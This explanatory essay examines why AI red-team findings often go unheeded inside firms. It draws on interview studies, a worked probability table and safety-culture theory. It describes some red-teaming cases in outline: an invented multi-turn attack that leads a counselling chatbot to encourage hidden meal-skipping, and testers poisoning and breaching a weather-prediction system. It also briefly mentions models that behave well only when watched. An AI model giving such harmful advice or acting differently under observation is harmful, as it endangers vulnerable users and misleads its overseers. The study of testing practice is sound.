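# Making ethical testing of AI systems valued inside the firms that build them

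## What ethical testing is and who does it

Ethical testing of an AI system means attacking it with permission to find faults that could harm people, so that someone can fix those faults. A tester might try to coax a chatbot into helping a stalker, or pose as a frightened teenager to see how it responds. Most people in the field call this work red teaming, and the group that does it a red team. A blue team defends and repairs the system. A finding is a fault or harm that a tester has documented and reported.

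Almost every company working on generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) now has some kind of red team workforce, according to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*. Governments have also pushed for testing. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required developers of high-risk models to share their red-team results, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose how they test them adversarially. But a firm can employ testers and advertise that it does, yet change very little in response to their findings. Understanding why this happens, and which internal changes would give testers more influence, requires studying the organisation as much as the software.

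### How it differs from other kinds of checking

Red teaming is part of a broader category of engineering work called testing, evaluation, validation and verification (*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025). The paper gives red teaming's main aim as coverage, meaning a view of all the ways a system could do harm. Other work in this category, and some outside it, is similar enough to red teaming to cause confusion.

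A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so models that take the same test get comparable scores. A red team has no fixed questions and changes its attack according to how the system responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this adaptability as red-teaming's key advantage. However, red-team results can't be converted into a failure rate. Forty successful attacks on a chatbot show forty ways to break it, but they don't measure how often ordinary users will run into trouble. Finding no faults is also only weak evidence that none exist, since red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

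Quality assurance checks that a product does what its makers intended, usually against a list they wrote beforehand. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, a security practitioner says that much so-called red teaming of generative AI is routine scanning of this kind, which should have happened anyway. He thinks red teams exist to look for things nobody has considered. His complaint is fair, but the two are harder to separate for generative AI, because a chatbot accepts any sentence a user can type and nobody can list all its correct answers in advance.

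An auditor judges a firm against a standard, often on behalf of outsiders, and so must have no stake in the firm. A red teamer is supposed to help the firm improve, and she needs what Singh and colleagues call independence of mind. She can have it while employed by the firm, though employment doesn't guarantee it.

Content moderators review what users post, mostly afterward, while red teamers examine what the company's own system produces and mostly try to do so before release. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the two groups deal with much of the same subject matter, such as hate speech, self-harm, child abuse, and misinformation.

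### The two meanings of "ethical"

The word "ethical" here comes from computer security, where it is mainly about permission. IBM's *What is ethical hacking?* gives the usual rules: the hacker gets the owner's consent, agrees which systems and methods are in scope, does no damage, and tells only the company what she found. During the 1990s people called such hackers white hats, to distinguish them from the black hats who broke in secretly. Gray hats fell in between because they had a good purpose but no permission. Falk, in *Gray Hat Hacking*, describes them as outsiders who break into an organisation's systems to secure them on its behalf, and judges the practice wrong under three ethical theories.

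Some testing is authorized but has no ethical purpose. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary, and NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* gives the team's objective as better security for the enterprise. Staff who try to steal their own employer's model fit that definition, even if they protect only the employer's property. Ethical testing needs both permission and the purpose of preventing harm to people, including people who never use the product.

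The second meaning is more contentious. A security specialist told Singh and colleagues that his community gets annoyed when people who test for fairness or transparency call it red teaming. Another practitioner disliked the label because it casts the company's users as the enemy, when much harm comes from bad answers to sincere questions. Testers also find some faults easier to agree on than others. Hardly anyone disputes that a model shouldn't leak private data, but reasonable colleagues can disagree about whether an answer is unfair or demeaning, and such findings are probably easier to dismiss.

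### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001 the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams, and the US Army began teaching officers at Fort Leavenworth how to challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

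The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency sent independent evaluators to attack classified systems to find their weaknesses. In the 1990s, companies hired "tiger teams" to do much the same. The attackers gradually became respectable. The US Senate invited a hacker collective to testify in 1998, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report faults.

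Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 to look for security holes, and later had it look for offensive and false output too. In 2022 OpenAI brought in experts to attack its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online for a fee) to attack a language model. In summer 2023, at the hacking conference DEF CON, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to break models from eight developers.

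Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way of questioning a plan while it could still change, but that AI firms now mostly ask testers to break a model that already exists. They would have red teams work at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem calls for AI at all and what the system must never do. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) makes the related criticism that current practice focuses on risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about, or that have caused public controversy.

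The historical part of this critique is weaker than the practical part. The security branch of red teaming attacked existing systems from its earliest days, so AI firms arguably inherited one part of the tradition and neglected the other. Majumdar and colleagues also rely on history and published work rather than a survey of firms, so it is unclear how common the narrow version is. Practitioners gave Singh and colleagues two decent reasons for testing late: a product's use and setting only become clear near the end, and a full exercise costs too much to repeat for every small change. Still, a tester who first sees a product when it is finished cannot usefully ask whether anyone should build it, and she will have to report any serious problem when the people in charge least want to hear about it.

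### Who does the testing

The most visible testers work in dedicated internal teams. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations at Microsoft's AI Red Team, said that her team flags problems in products before they ship, other groups do the full measurement, and the product developers fix the problems.

Much testing happens outside such teams. Engineers try to break features as they build them, and staff in legal or trust-and-safety departments test alongside their main jobs. These part-time testers know the system and have secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues note that they may not be free to refuse a request to test, and that few have training in law, languages or ethics.

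Firms also pay outsiders to test their systems. In an early project, Anthropic instructed several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". Smaller companies that can't afford their own team may hire specialist vendors.

Domain experts bring knowledge that the engineers lack. OpenAI consulted more than 50 of them before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, though most came from cybersecurity or trust and safety. A physician who also works in machine learning told Singh and colleagues that models do well on medical licensing questions, but that these questions don't really reflect the practice of medicine, and that clinicians know where the failures will be. Sometimes the relevant expertise comes from living a different life from the developers. At DEF CON, a student from a small town in India exposed a weakness when she asked a model about her town and got generic filler.

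Outside evaluators include academics, government institutes and non-profit groups. Most work from a distance, but some, called embedded assessors, work inside a firm with access to its internal models, data or staff. Testers at a distance can know too little about a system to know where to look for failures, though testers who know it too well tend to look for the failures they already expect.

### One finding in five steps

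An invented case shows how a test finding moves through a company. The company is six weeks from launching a counselling chatbot for people with anxiety and low mood. It has a small red team and some contract testers.

**Choosing what to test.** The product manager and the head of the red team list the harms to test for, such as privacy leaks, suicide and false medical claims. They add eating disorders only because a consulting psychologist insists. Whoever writes the scope and holds the budget controls this step, which matters because testers rarely find harms that nobody asked them to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, varying only the instructions. Attacks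 succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of the harm, and less often when they included an explicit definition of it. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. The attackers were language models, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to people.

A contract tester poses as a woman recovering from an eating disorder who wants to lose weight before a wedding. The chatbot refuses when she asks directly for a crash diet. Twenty messages later, after she has recast the diet as self-discipline, it praises her for skipping meals and suggests how to hide this from her family. The tester chooses how to attack the chatbot, but its developers decide which version she sees, how many days she has, and whether she can examine anything beyond the chat window.

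**Reporting.** She repeats the conversation ten times and gets dangerous advice four times. The result becomes a finding once she has saved the transcripts and written up who could be harmed, how badly and how easily. She chooses the wording, but the head of the red team sets the severity rating, and the confidentiality agreement she signed limits who else may read the finding.

The launch is now nine days away. The product manager can delay it, block the topic for now, launch and fix the fault later, or accept the risk. The tester can advise if asked. Leaving a fault alone isn't necessarily a bad decision, and Majumdar and colleagues accept that organisations need not act on every risk a red team raises. But the product manager who makes this decision is also responsible for the launch date.

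**Repairing.** The blue team, in this case the engineers who train the model and build its filters, makes the repairs. Good practice, according to Majumdar and colleagues, is to track each issue, rank it by risk, apply a fix and check that the fix creates no new problem. A crude filter could easily create one here by making the chatbot refuse to talk about food with people who badly need to. The engineers control this step, and the tester tries again only if they invite her. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems that red teams identify have led to a fix. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which discusses security tests of AI organisations, lists the lack of any means to enforce repairs as a frequent weakness, along with thin resources and limits on what testers may attack, but gives no counts.

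So the tester runs one of the five steps and shares another. Other people run the remaining three, and several of them are responsible for a launch.

### Three levels of culture

Job descriptions partly explain who controls what, and habit explains the rest. Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provided a useful scheme for studying such habits. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985), he divided an organisation's culture into three levels according to how easily an observer can see them.

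Visible practices are what a newcomer notices in the first week. In the chatbot company, the red team presents new findings in the product meeting every week. Stated values are what people say they believe, such as a line in the staff handbook that any tester may raise a concern that holds up a launch. Unspoken assumptions are beliefs that members take for granted and seldom put into words. Everyone on the testing team might know, without being told, that a finding in the last two weeks before launch goes on the list for the next version.

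Schein thought the third level best explained how people behave. It is also the hardest to examine, because people asked about it tend to answer from the second. An outsider who read the handbook and sat in on the weekly meeting would conclude that this company takes its testers seriously, but the contract tester, with nine days to go, would probably know that it doesn't. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and assumptions that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other goals. It has the same three levels, and a firm can change the first two without changing the third.

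## How testers come to be marginalised

The contract tester in the counselling-chatbot example found a dangerous fault nine days before launch, and other people decided what to do about it. Suppose they filed her report away, launched on schedule, and did the same with the next twenty reports. The company would still have testers, a testing budget and a weekly meeting about findings. Testing is marginalised when it takes place but has little influence on what the firm builds or releases.

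### Three testers or fifty

Under this definition, a testing team can be small without being marginalised. In a hypothetical example, one firm employs three testers, who report ten serious findings in a year. The firm changes its products in response to seven, and for the other three a manager reads the report and writes down why she accepts the risk. Another firm employs fifty testers, who file four hundred reports in a database that no product manager opens. Only the second firm's testing is marginalised, although its team is much larger.

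Secrecy doesn't show that testers are marginalised either. A firm may keep every finding confidential, perhaps because publishing an attack would help attackers, and still rebuild a product in response to one. Outsiders can't tell from the silence whether the firm acts on its findings or ignores them. Testers' popularity is also a poor guide. Product managers may dread a visit from the team of three because its reports have consequences, and they would have little reason to resent reports they could ignore.

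Counting changes would mislead, though, because a team that tests a well-built product will have little to change, and a firm can accept every quick, cheap fix while refusing the slow or expensive ones. It is probably better to look only at serious findings that would have taken substantial time or money to fix, and to ask whether someone with authority over the release read them and could have decided differently. The three testers pass this check even on the findings where they lost the argument.

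### Seventeen interviews, or fifteen

The most detailed evidence on how AI red teams lose influence comes from *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study of people in China who attack generative AI systems or work closely with those who do. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. They excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories because that work concerned faulty cloth, not harm to users.

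The paper gives the number of interviews as 17 in some places and 15 in others, probably because the authors used the first two, with participants P1 and P2, to refine their questions and counted only the other 15 as the formal study. The breakdown by employer fits this explanation because it covers 15 people. Six handled AI risks inside technology companies, two worked for outside testing firms, two worked on government projects and five were university researchers, so nearly half of the formal sample didn't work for a company.

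Participants were 26 years old on average, more than half had been testing for less than a year, and only two were women. The interviews lasted 46 minutes on average and covered daily tasks, attack methods, dealings with other departments before and after a tester identified a risk, and how testers coped with harmful material.

Two researchers separately read a first batch of five to ten transcripts, attaching short labels to passages without a fixed list of themes, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They then sorted the labels using a scheme adapted from media studies, which separates the influences on people's work into levels. Their version had three: the individual, the organisation and the technology. This produced 266 labels in 31 categories. From these the researchers identified three organisational dynamics that weaken red teaming, which they call resistance, "mediocracy"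 and inertia. The method is good at finding mechanisms that nobody had thought to ask about, but it can't measure how often they operate, and other researchers might have grouped the same material differently.

### Testing as the last pass

Ren and colleagues use "resistance" to describe cases where testers find a serious fault and the organisation refuses to make the change it requires. Much of this resistance is due to late testing. Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release.

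P7, who worked for an outside testing firm, recalled an exercise in which pressure built from the start. By the fifth day, his boss was hinting that his team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

P8, also a contract tester, attacked an AI system for weather prediction. His team first got it to produce fake news of weather disasters, with some entertaining touches. The leaders liked the result and thought it might draw traffic on social media. The team then got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the system. This flaw lay in the architecture and called for a redesign, and the defenders (the blue team) had no means of repairing it. The leaders were furious and ordered P8's team to stop attacking. P8 said that they too wanted the blue team to win.

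The paper also classes a milder case as resistance. P11 tested an app that lets people try on clothes and make-up virtually, and early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required for release. This put the team under a lot of pressure, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Her testing sounds unwelcome rather than marginalised, because Apple's standard gave the company a strong reason to fix what she found.

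The counselling chatbot shows why problems found by late testing are so hard to fix. At the design stage, the team could decide in one meeting that the product won't discuss dieting, or could set aside money for training data on eating disorders. Once the model exists, the same decision means retraining it or adding a filter that may block harmless conversations. Nine days before launch, it also means moving a date that executives have announced. The harm to the user is the same throughout, but preventing it becomes more expensive and disruptive, and more people would have to admit a mistake.

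Ren and colleagues attribute this resistance partly to sunk costs. Money already spent is gone whether or not the firm repairs the fault, so it is no reason to leave the fault alone. A manager who resists on that ground is defending an old decision, and the firm could give the new decision to someone who didn't make the old one. But rework and delay would add new costs, which a sensible manager will weigh and only earlier testing can reduce. Ren and colleagues don't separate these two motives or give figures for what late repairs cost.

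P7 and P8 both worked for firms that sell testing, where managers know that the firm may lose its next contract if a tester embarrasses the client. Their accounts are therefore better evidence about hired testers than about a company's own staff.

### Testing to the minimum

"Mediocracy" is the study's term for organisations that are willing to deal with harms but remove only the worst, usually to satisfy a regulator. P10 worked at a large social media company whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues divided up a list of keywords, checked that the system didn't use them, and discussed only what was on the list. P13, an outside expert on a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion online. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any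 of them.

P3, who worked on AI-generated content for an online shopping platform, said her company put shareholders first because violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out. It would avoid being the least compliant company and aim to be "the second least". She said that being the safest would make the product worse for customers.

The paper's table of participants lists fifty people on P10's red team, the same number as on the neglected team in the invented example. Yet his work probably did affect the product, since his employer had good reason to keep banned words out of public comments. But he couldn't influence the choice of harms to look for. A red team can therefore have plenty of influence over one kind of harm and none over another, so it makes more sense to ask which harms a firm has marginalised than whether it has marginalised its testers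 overall.

Companies anywhere could develop the habit of testing for whatever an authority will check, although those outside China answer to different authorities. The Chinese lists, compiled by agencies that monitor public opinion, presumably serve the state's purposes as well as users' safety. Even within this sample, regulation doesn't fully determine what firms do. P14's company was building a psychological therapy app, and when people helping to test it showed signs of distress, staff met them in person and brought in a counsellor. P14 described this as a duty to people who were helping the company.

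### Thinking like the developers

Ren and colleagues use the term "inertia" for settings that discourage close examination of the system. Testers in these settings don't find much, so managers have nothing to resist, and a short list of findings is little evidence of how safe the system is.

This heading covers several different problems. P5 said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs from the same angle, so they try attacks the developers have already defended against. P13's manager told the team to use their imaginations and skip any attack already described online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. The team would therefore not have found any that the engineers had missed. P14's company asked psychologists for advice, but the questionnaires they recommended confused or annoyed people when a chatbot administered them, and the company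 had to shorten them. The psychologists knew therapy well but had little experience of how people behave with a chatbot.

The evidence here is thinner than for resistance. P5 was a university researcher and P13 an outside expert, so only P14 was describing his own company. The problem still deserves attention, because managers would have little reason to suspect it when testers and developers get on well, the reports are short, and the launch goes ahead on time.

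### Who gets the job

Ren and colleagues also call red teaming "marginalized labor", meaning both that organisations give the work little weight and that people with little authority do a large share of it.

On one government project that P7 described, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. P4's red team consisted of four part-time interns. The testers' low seniority is probably better evidence of marginalisation than their small numbers. Repairing a system can take more people than breaking it, so a larger blue team may only reflect the amount of work. The authors also write that red teams are consistently small, but their own table includes one of fifty people and another of twenty to thirty. An intern, however, is in a weak position to tell a senior engineer that his design is unsafe, and she may have left before anyone checks whether he fixed it.

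The account of pornographic content comes mainly from P3, one of the two women in the study. When she joined her team, most of the people checking AI-generated pornography were men. Men who found the work distressing moved to other tasks or resigned, and one who had left told her it had affected his sex life. Managers regarded women as more stable and less likely to quit, and steered new female colleagues towards the job until women did all of it. The psychological harm of such work is a problem in itself, but in this account managers also treated the men's discomfort as a reason to reassign the work and apparently assumed that the women would put up with it.

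It is hard to tell from these interviews whether testers' low standing causes their low influence or results from it. Managers may ignore findings because interns deliver them, in which case they would pay more attention to senior testers. Or managers may give the work to interns because they never intended to act on the findings, in which case promoting the testers would change little. Both could be true in the same company.

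One episode suggests that a red team's position can improve. P7 didn't have enough convincing false information to feed into the models he was attacking, and he found that ChatGPT could rewrite one good example into many. His colleagues adopted the method, and the red team, which had been the smaller side, eventually began to lead the exercises. But P7's boss still wanted the blue team to win, so leading an exercise may not mean influencing the product.

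### How far the evidence reaches

This sample can't show how common these problems are. The participants were mostly young and new to the job, some were recruited through acquaintances, and people with a grievance may have been more eager to talk. Apart from one with a product manager, the interviews covered only the testers' side. The study didn't track which findings led to repairs, and it had no comparison group of influential teams that might have shown what those teams do differently. Still, a few well-described cases are enough to establish that a mechanism exists, and the weather case in particular is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

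One rough count comes from algorithm auditing, a neighbouring field. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The figure doesn't show how often this happened to each auditor, and it would include someone who had nine in ten recommendations implemented.

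### What earlier studies of ethics staff found

Before researchers studied red teams, several groups interviewed "responsible AI" staff, who advise product teams on matters such as fairness and privacy. These staff mostly review systems rather than attack them, but their position in the firm is similar to a red team's because they also bring unwelcome news to product teams with a launch date to meet.

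In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Most commonly, organisations acted only when the press or a regulator pushed them. Eleven of the 26 people did responsible AI work voluntarily on top of their official jobs, and many volunteers didn't know how to present it in their performance reviews. Several organisations set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release.

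Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and described three obstacles. The most familiar is the priority given to product launches. A former engineer told them that no vice-president was willing to stand behind an ethics team that got in the way of one. A director at another point in the interviews bristled when they asked whether he had ever consulted his company's fairness team. He said he hadn't needed to because the company was well managed and such problems rarely came up, though academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

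Another obstacle was measurement. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence linking the platform to real-world harm, strong enough to show that leaving engagement alone would cost the company more money than restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The company had engagement figures readily available, but it wasn't set up to collect the data needed to measure harm. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues more broadly that the authority of numbers in AI ethics pushes aside what people know from lived experience. Red teamers have an advantage because they can show a manager the conversation in which the system failed. But they can't easily turn successful attacks into a failure rate, which is the kind of number people in product meetings tend to want.

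The remaining obstacle is that technology companies reorganise constantly. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships with engineers and middle managers, so each reorganisation could wipe out influence that had taken months to build. Ali and colleagues describe the overall result as decoupling, a gap between what a company promises in its policies and what it does in practice. Individuals carried the risk of closing that gap. One man left the company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch and to have no protection if he did.

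Two studies by Widder and his colleagues look more closely at who gets listened to, and about what. For the more recent one, *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had three corporate teams and a group of activists play a card game about what could go wrong with various technologies. They then interviewed nearly all of the 16 players about how such discussions went outside the game. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with twenty years at the company seemed to be wrong, she would wonder whether the mistake was hers. Others were careful about what they said in front of managers. Members of one team played alongside their manager and said they felt free to speak, but their job was to give ethical advice and they had done it together for some time.

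The players also described how colleagues could end a discussion without disputing anything. An engineer might call a problem an edge case that would never happen, or people might treat it as out of scope. One man said ethics wasn't his job because a specialist committee dealt with it. A dedicated red team could have the same side effect if developers conclude that worrying about harm is someone else's job.

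*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 people, mostly software engineers, and interviewed 21 of them. It sorted ethical concerns by how much each one called into question, from a bug, a feature or a whole product up to the organisation's reason for existing. The more a concern threatened established goals, the harder it was to resolve. An engineer at a payday lender thought there was no point in raising his concern, since it amounted to asking the founders to close the business.

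Even reports of small faults could be dismissed, however. One engineer reported an error in safety simulations for lifting cranes, and his employer investigated at once. He also objected to software that rounded map coordinates in a way that could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested a simple fix, having the software answer "maybe" for houses near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. The flood fix doesn't sound much harder than correcting the crane error. The difference was that several crane accidents had already frightened the people in charge, while the harm from the rounding would fall on strangers. P8's weather case combined both difficulties, because his finding threatened the whole design and the people who would have suffered from a failed forecast weren't involved.

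This can happen even when managers and engineers are not callous. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) covers a 2024 survey of 421 developers, over half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The survey was of developers in general, not testers, but it suggests that concern about harm is fairly widespread in the industry and that something other than indifference stops people from acting on it.

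Ren and colleagues cite the earlier papers, so it isn't surprising that some of their themes are similar. But their cases are new, and they come from another country and a different occupation. That makes it less likely that the earlier findings reflected only the habits of American technology companies or the vagueness of ethics as a subject. P8's case is evidence against the vagueness explanation, because he had a working demonstration of a serious flaw and it didn't help him.

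### Would earlier testing and user research help?

Ren and colleagues mainly recommend that firms build red teaming into the whole development process, starting with design, and connect red teamers with research on users. They didn't try out either recommendation.

Early testing can avoid expensive late repairs, and some of the staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed support it. They had good experiences when product teams consulted them while an idea was still taking shape, because their suggestions could change its direction. One of them, a philosopher by training, thought that most of the anger at ethics reviews would disappear if they took place sooner. But he also asked why teams came so late. Teams that seek advice early may be the ones that already care about it, in which case early consultation is partly a sign of the staff's influence rather than its cause. If a company forces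 reluctant teams to consult earlier, they may still ignore the advice.

Early testing also has a technical limit. Testers can question a plan before a model exists, but they can't attack the model, and some faults appear only after training. So the firm will still need a late round of testing, with all the pressure that brings.

This remedy is also in tension with the authors' own account of inertia. Red teamers who join a project at the design stage will spend months with the developers, learn how they think and perhaps come to share their blind spots. They may also find it awkward to attack a design they helped choose. A firm could have one group advise on the design and another attack the result, but a company whose red team consists of four interns is unlikely to pay for both. Ren and colleagues suggest bringing in members of the public for fresh ideas, which would help with the familiarity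 problem but not the cost.

Testers gave vague and inconsistent answers when interviewers asked whom they were protecting, and the argument for user research starts from this weakness in their work. One said people who easily believe others, another said teenagers, and P11 said only the customers of her company's platform. Knowing users better would give testers more to look for. P7's team, for example, surveyed users and concluded that an older person who receives one false alert from an AI weather service is unlikely to trust the technology again. The proposed research would also cover malicious users, and P7's company already recruited aggressive users to join its red-team attacks.

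User research would probably help most against inertia, since users do things that developers don't expect. It might also show a company which harms its keyword list misses. It looks weak against resistance. P8 didn't need a survey to prove that the weather system was open to attack, and the man who objected to the insurance software had lost belongings in a flood himself. Widder and colleagues conclude from their survey and interviews that helping engineers to spot ethical problems is not enough when they lack the power to get them fixed, and the same objection applies here. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that user research would also add to the load on people who already find the work exhausting.

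User research could still help indirectly, by giving testers arguments that product managers accept. One of the ethics workers in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product. This works well when the safer product is also the better one, but users may enjoy a fault, such as a counselling chatbot's habit of agreeing with everything they say. The research may then show that customers prefer the version the testers want to change, and the outcome depends on who has the authority to decide. In 2020, participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference recommended that organisations create veto powers at several levels.

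## The argument that AI safety depends on how firms work

A cleverer attack wouldn't have helped P8, whose team had to stop once it had exposed a serious flaw in the weather system. If his case is typical, making AI safer requires changes in how firms treat findings as well as better ways of producing them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A test lowers risk only if someone reports the finding, someone with authority believes it, and someone acts on it.
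2. Deadlines, rank and rewards largely decide whether those things happen.
3. Better test methods don't by themselves change deadlines, rank or rewards.

So safety depends on organisation as well as technology.

The claim about reporting findings and acting on them is close to a truism, although expecting a red team may itself lead engineers to build more carefully. The claim about deadlines, rank and rewards is empirical. The interviews with red teamers and ethics staff show that these pressures can determine what happens to a finding, but nobody has measured how often they do.

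The claim about test methods is the weakest. The tester of the counselling chatbot had only ten runs of one conversation to show. If she had software that ran ten thousand varied conversations and produced a failure rate, the product manager would find her harder to dismiss. A quick, cheap repair method would also make the firm more likely to use it. Technology can therefore influence the organisational steps, though a manager determined to launch can still ignore a reliable failure rate.

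### What the argument looks like in numbers

As an invented example, suppose a firm's chatbots have 1,000 serious faults. Testers find 80% of them (800) and report 70% of those (560). Managers believe 60% of the reports (336), and the firm fixes half of the faults in those reports (168). Each serious fault therefore has a 16.8% chance of being fixed.

| Scenario | Found | Reported | Believed | Fixed | All four |
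|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.168 |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.210 |
| More fixes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.302 |
| Poor detection | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.021 |
| Poor detection, more fixes | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.038 |

Compared with the starting point, perfect detection would remove 42 more faults per thousand, and raising the chance of a fix to 0.9 would remove about 134 more. Improving detection helps less because detection was already good.

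The result changes if testers find only one fault in ten. The firm then removes 21 faults per thousand. Raising the chance of a fix to 0.9 increases this to only 38, while raising detection from 0.1 back to 0.8 increases it to 168. Even a firm that reported, believed and fixed everything its testers found would remove only 100 if they still found one fault in ten. With these figures, making detection perfect would remove more faults than making the organisation perfect whenever testers currently find less than 21% of the faults.

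A firm can't easily tell which situation it is in. It can count the faults people reported and fixed, but not the ones nobody found. The detection rate probably also differs a lot between harms. Testers may find most of the ways to get diet advice out of a chatbot, but very few of the cases where a model behaves well only because it is being watched.

The example also treats the four chances as independent, which they aren't. Testers who see that nobody fixes anything may stop writing reports, so a firm that fixes more faults may also hear about more of them. A chance of 1 that a report is believed wouldn't be ideal either, because some reports are wrong and the firm would waste effort on them.

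### Safety culture

Safety culture is the usual name for what governs the last three steps. The term comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its 1986 report on the explosion at Chernobyl that April. The group's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. Under that definition, safety culture is a good thing that a plant either has or lacks. The earlier definition, based on how much weight safety gets, is neutral, so every firm has a safety culture, though it may be a bad one.

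Chernobyl shows how hard it is to separate organisation from technology. The panel's 1986 report put most of the blame on the operators, who had broken rules during a test of the plant's safety equipment. In 1992 the panel revised this view, giving much more weight to the reactor's design. The control rods could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down. Engineers had seen this in 1983 at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, but the designers did little about it and the Chernobyl operators never got a proper warning. In terms of the worked example, engineers had found the fault, but the Soviet nuclear industry failed at the later steps. But better control rods would also have prevented the accident, or at least made it much less severe, whatever the operators' habits.

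### Can a good organisation prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any organizational culture could make some technologies safe. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It calls a system interactively complex when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't readily see. A system is tightly coupled when one event leads to the next so quickly or rigidly that nobody can step in. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine into a disaster, however careful the staff. He called such accidents normal because they arise from the system itself.

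Perrow thought extra safety devices might make things worse, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. He also thought complexity and tight coupling placed contradictory demands on managers, because complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control. He advised abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons rather than trying to run them better.

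Beginning in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which mostly avoided the accidents Perrow's theory predicted. They reported that even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck had a duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger. Rank governed routine work, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. This seems to answer Perrow's point about contradictory demands, because the same crew could switch between central control and improvisation. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), condensed the research into five habits: worrying about small failures, distrusting simple explanations, watching front-line work closely, preparing to recover from errors, and deferring to expertise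 over rank.

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so their studies can't show that these habits caused those records. Less reliable organisations may have had the same habits.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, put the two theories to a more demanding test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses in the archives on US nuclear weapons during the Cold War, a case that had seemed to support the Berkeley view because the military was well funded and disciplined and had avoided accidental nuclear war. In 1968, for example, a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The air force kept a bomber circling there so that its crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. If the plane had hit the radar, this precaution against error could have caused a false alarm, because commanders might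 have taken the silence for a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. His explanation was partly political. Officers and agencies had reasons to play down their mistakes, and so learned less from them. La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had attributed to the Berkeley researchers a stronger theory than they held. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an organisation can make accidents much rarer without being able to rule them out. They differ most over whether to run the riskiest systems at all.

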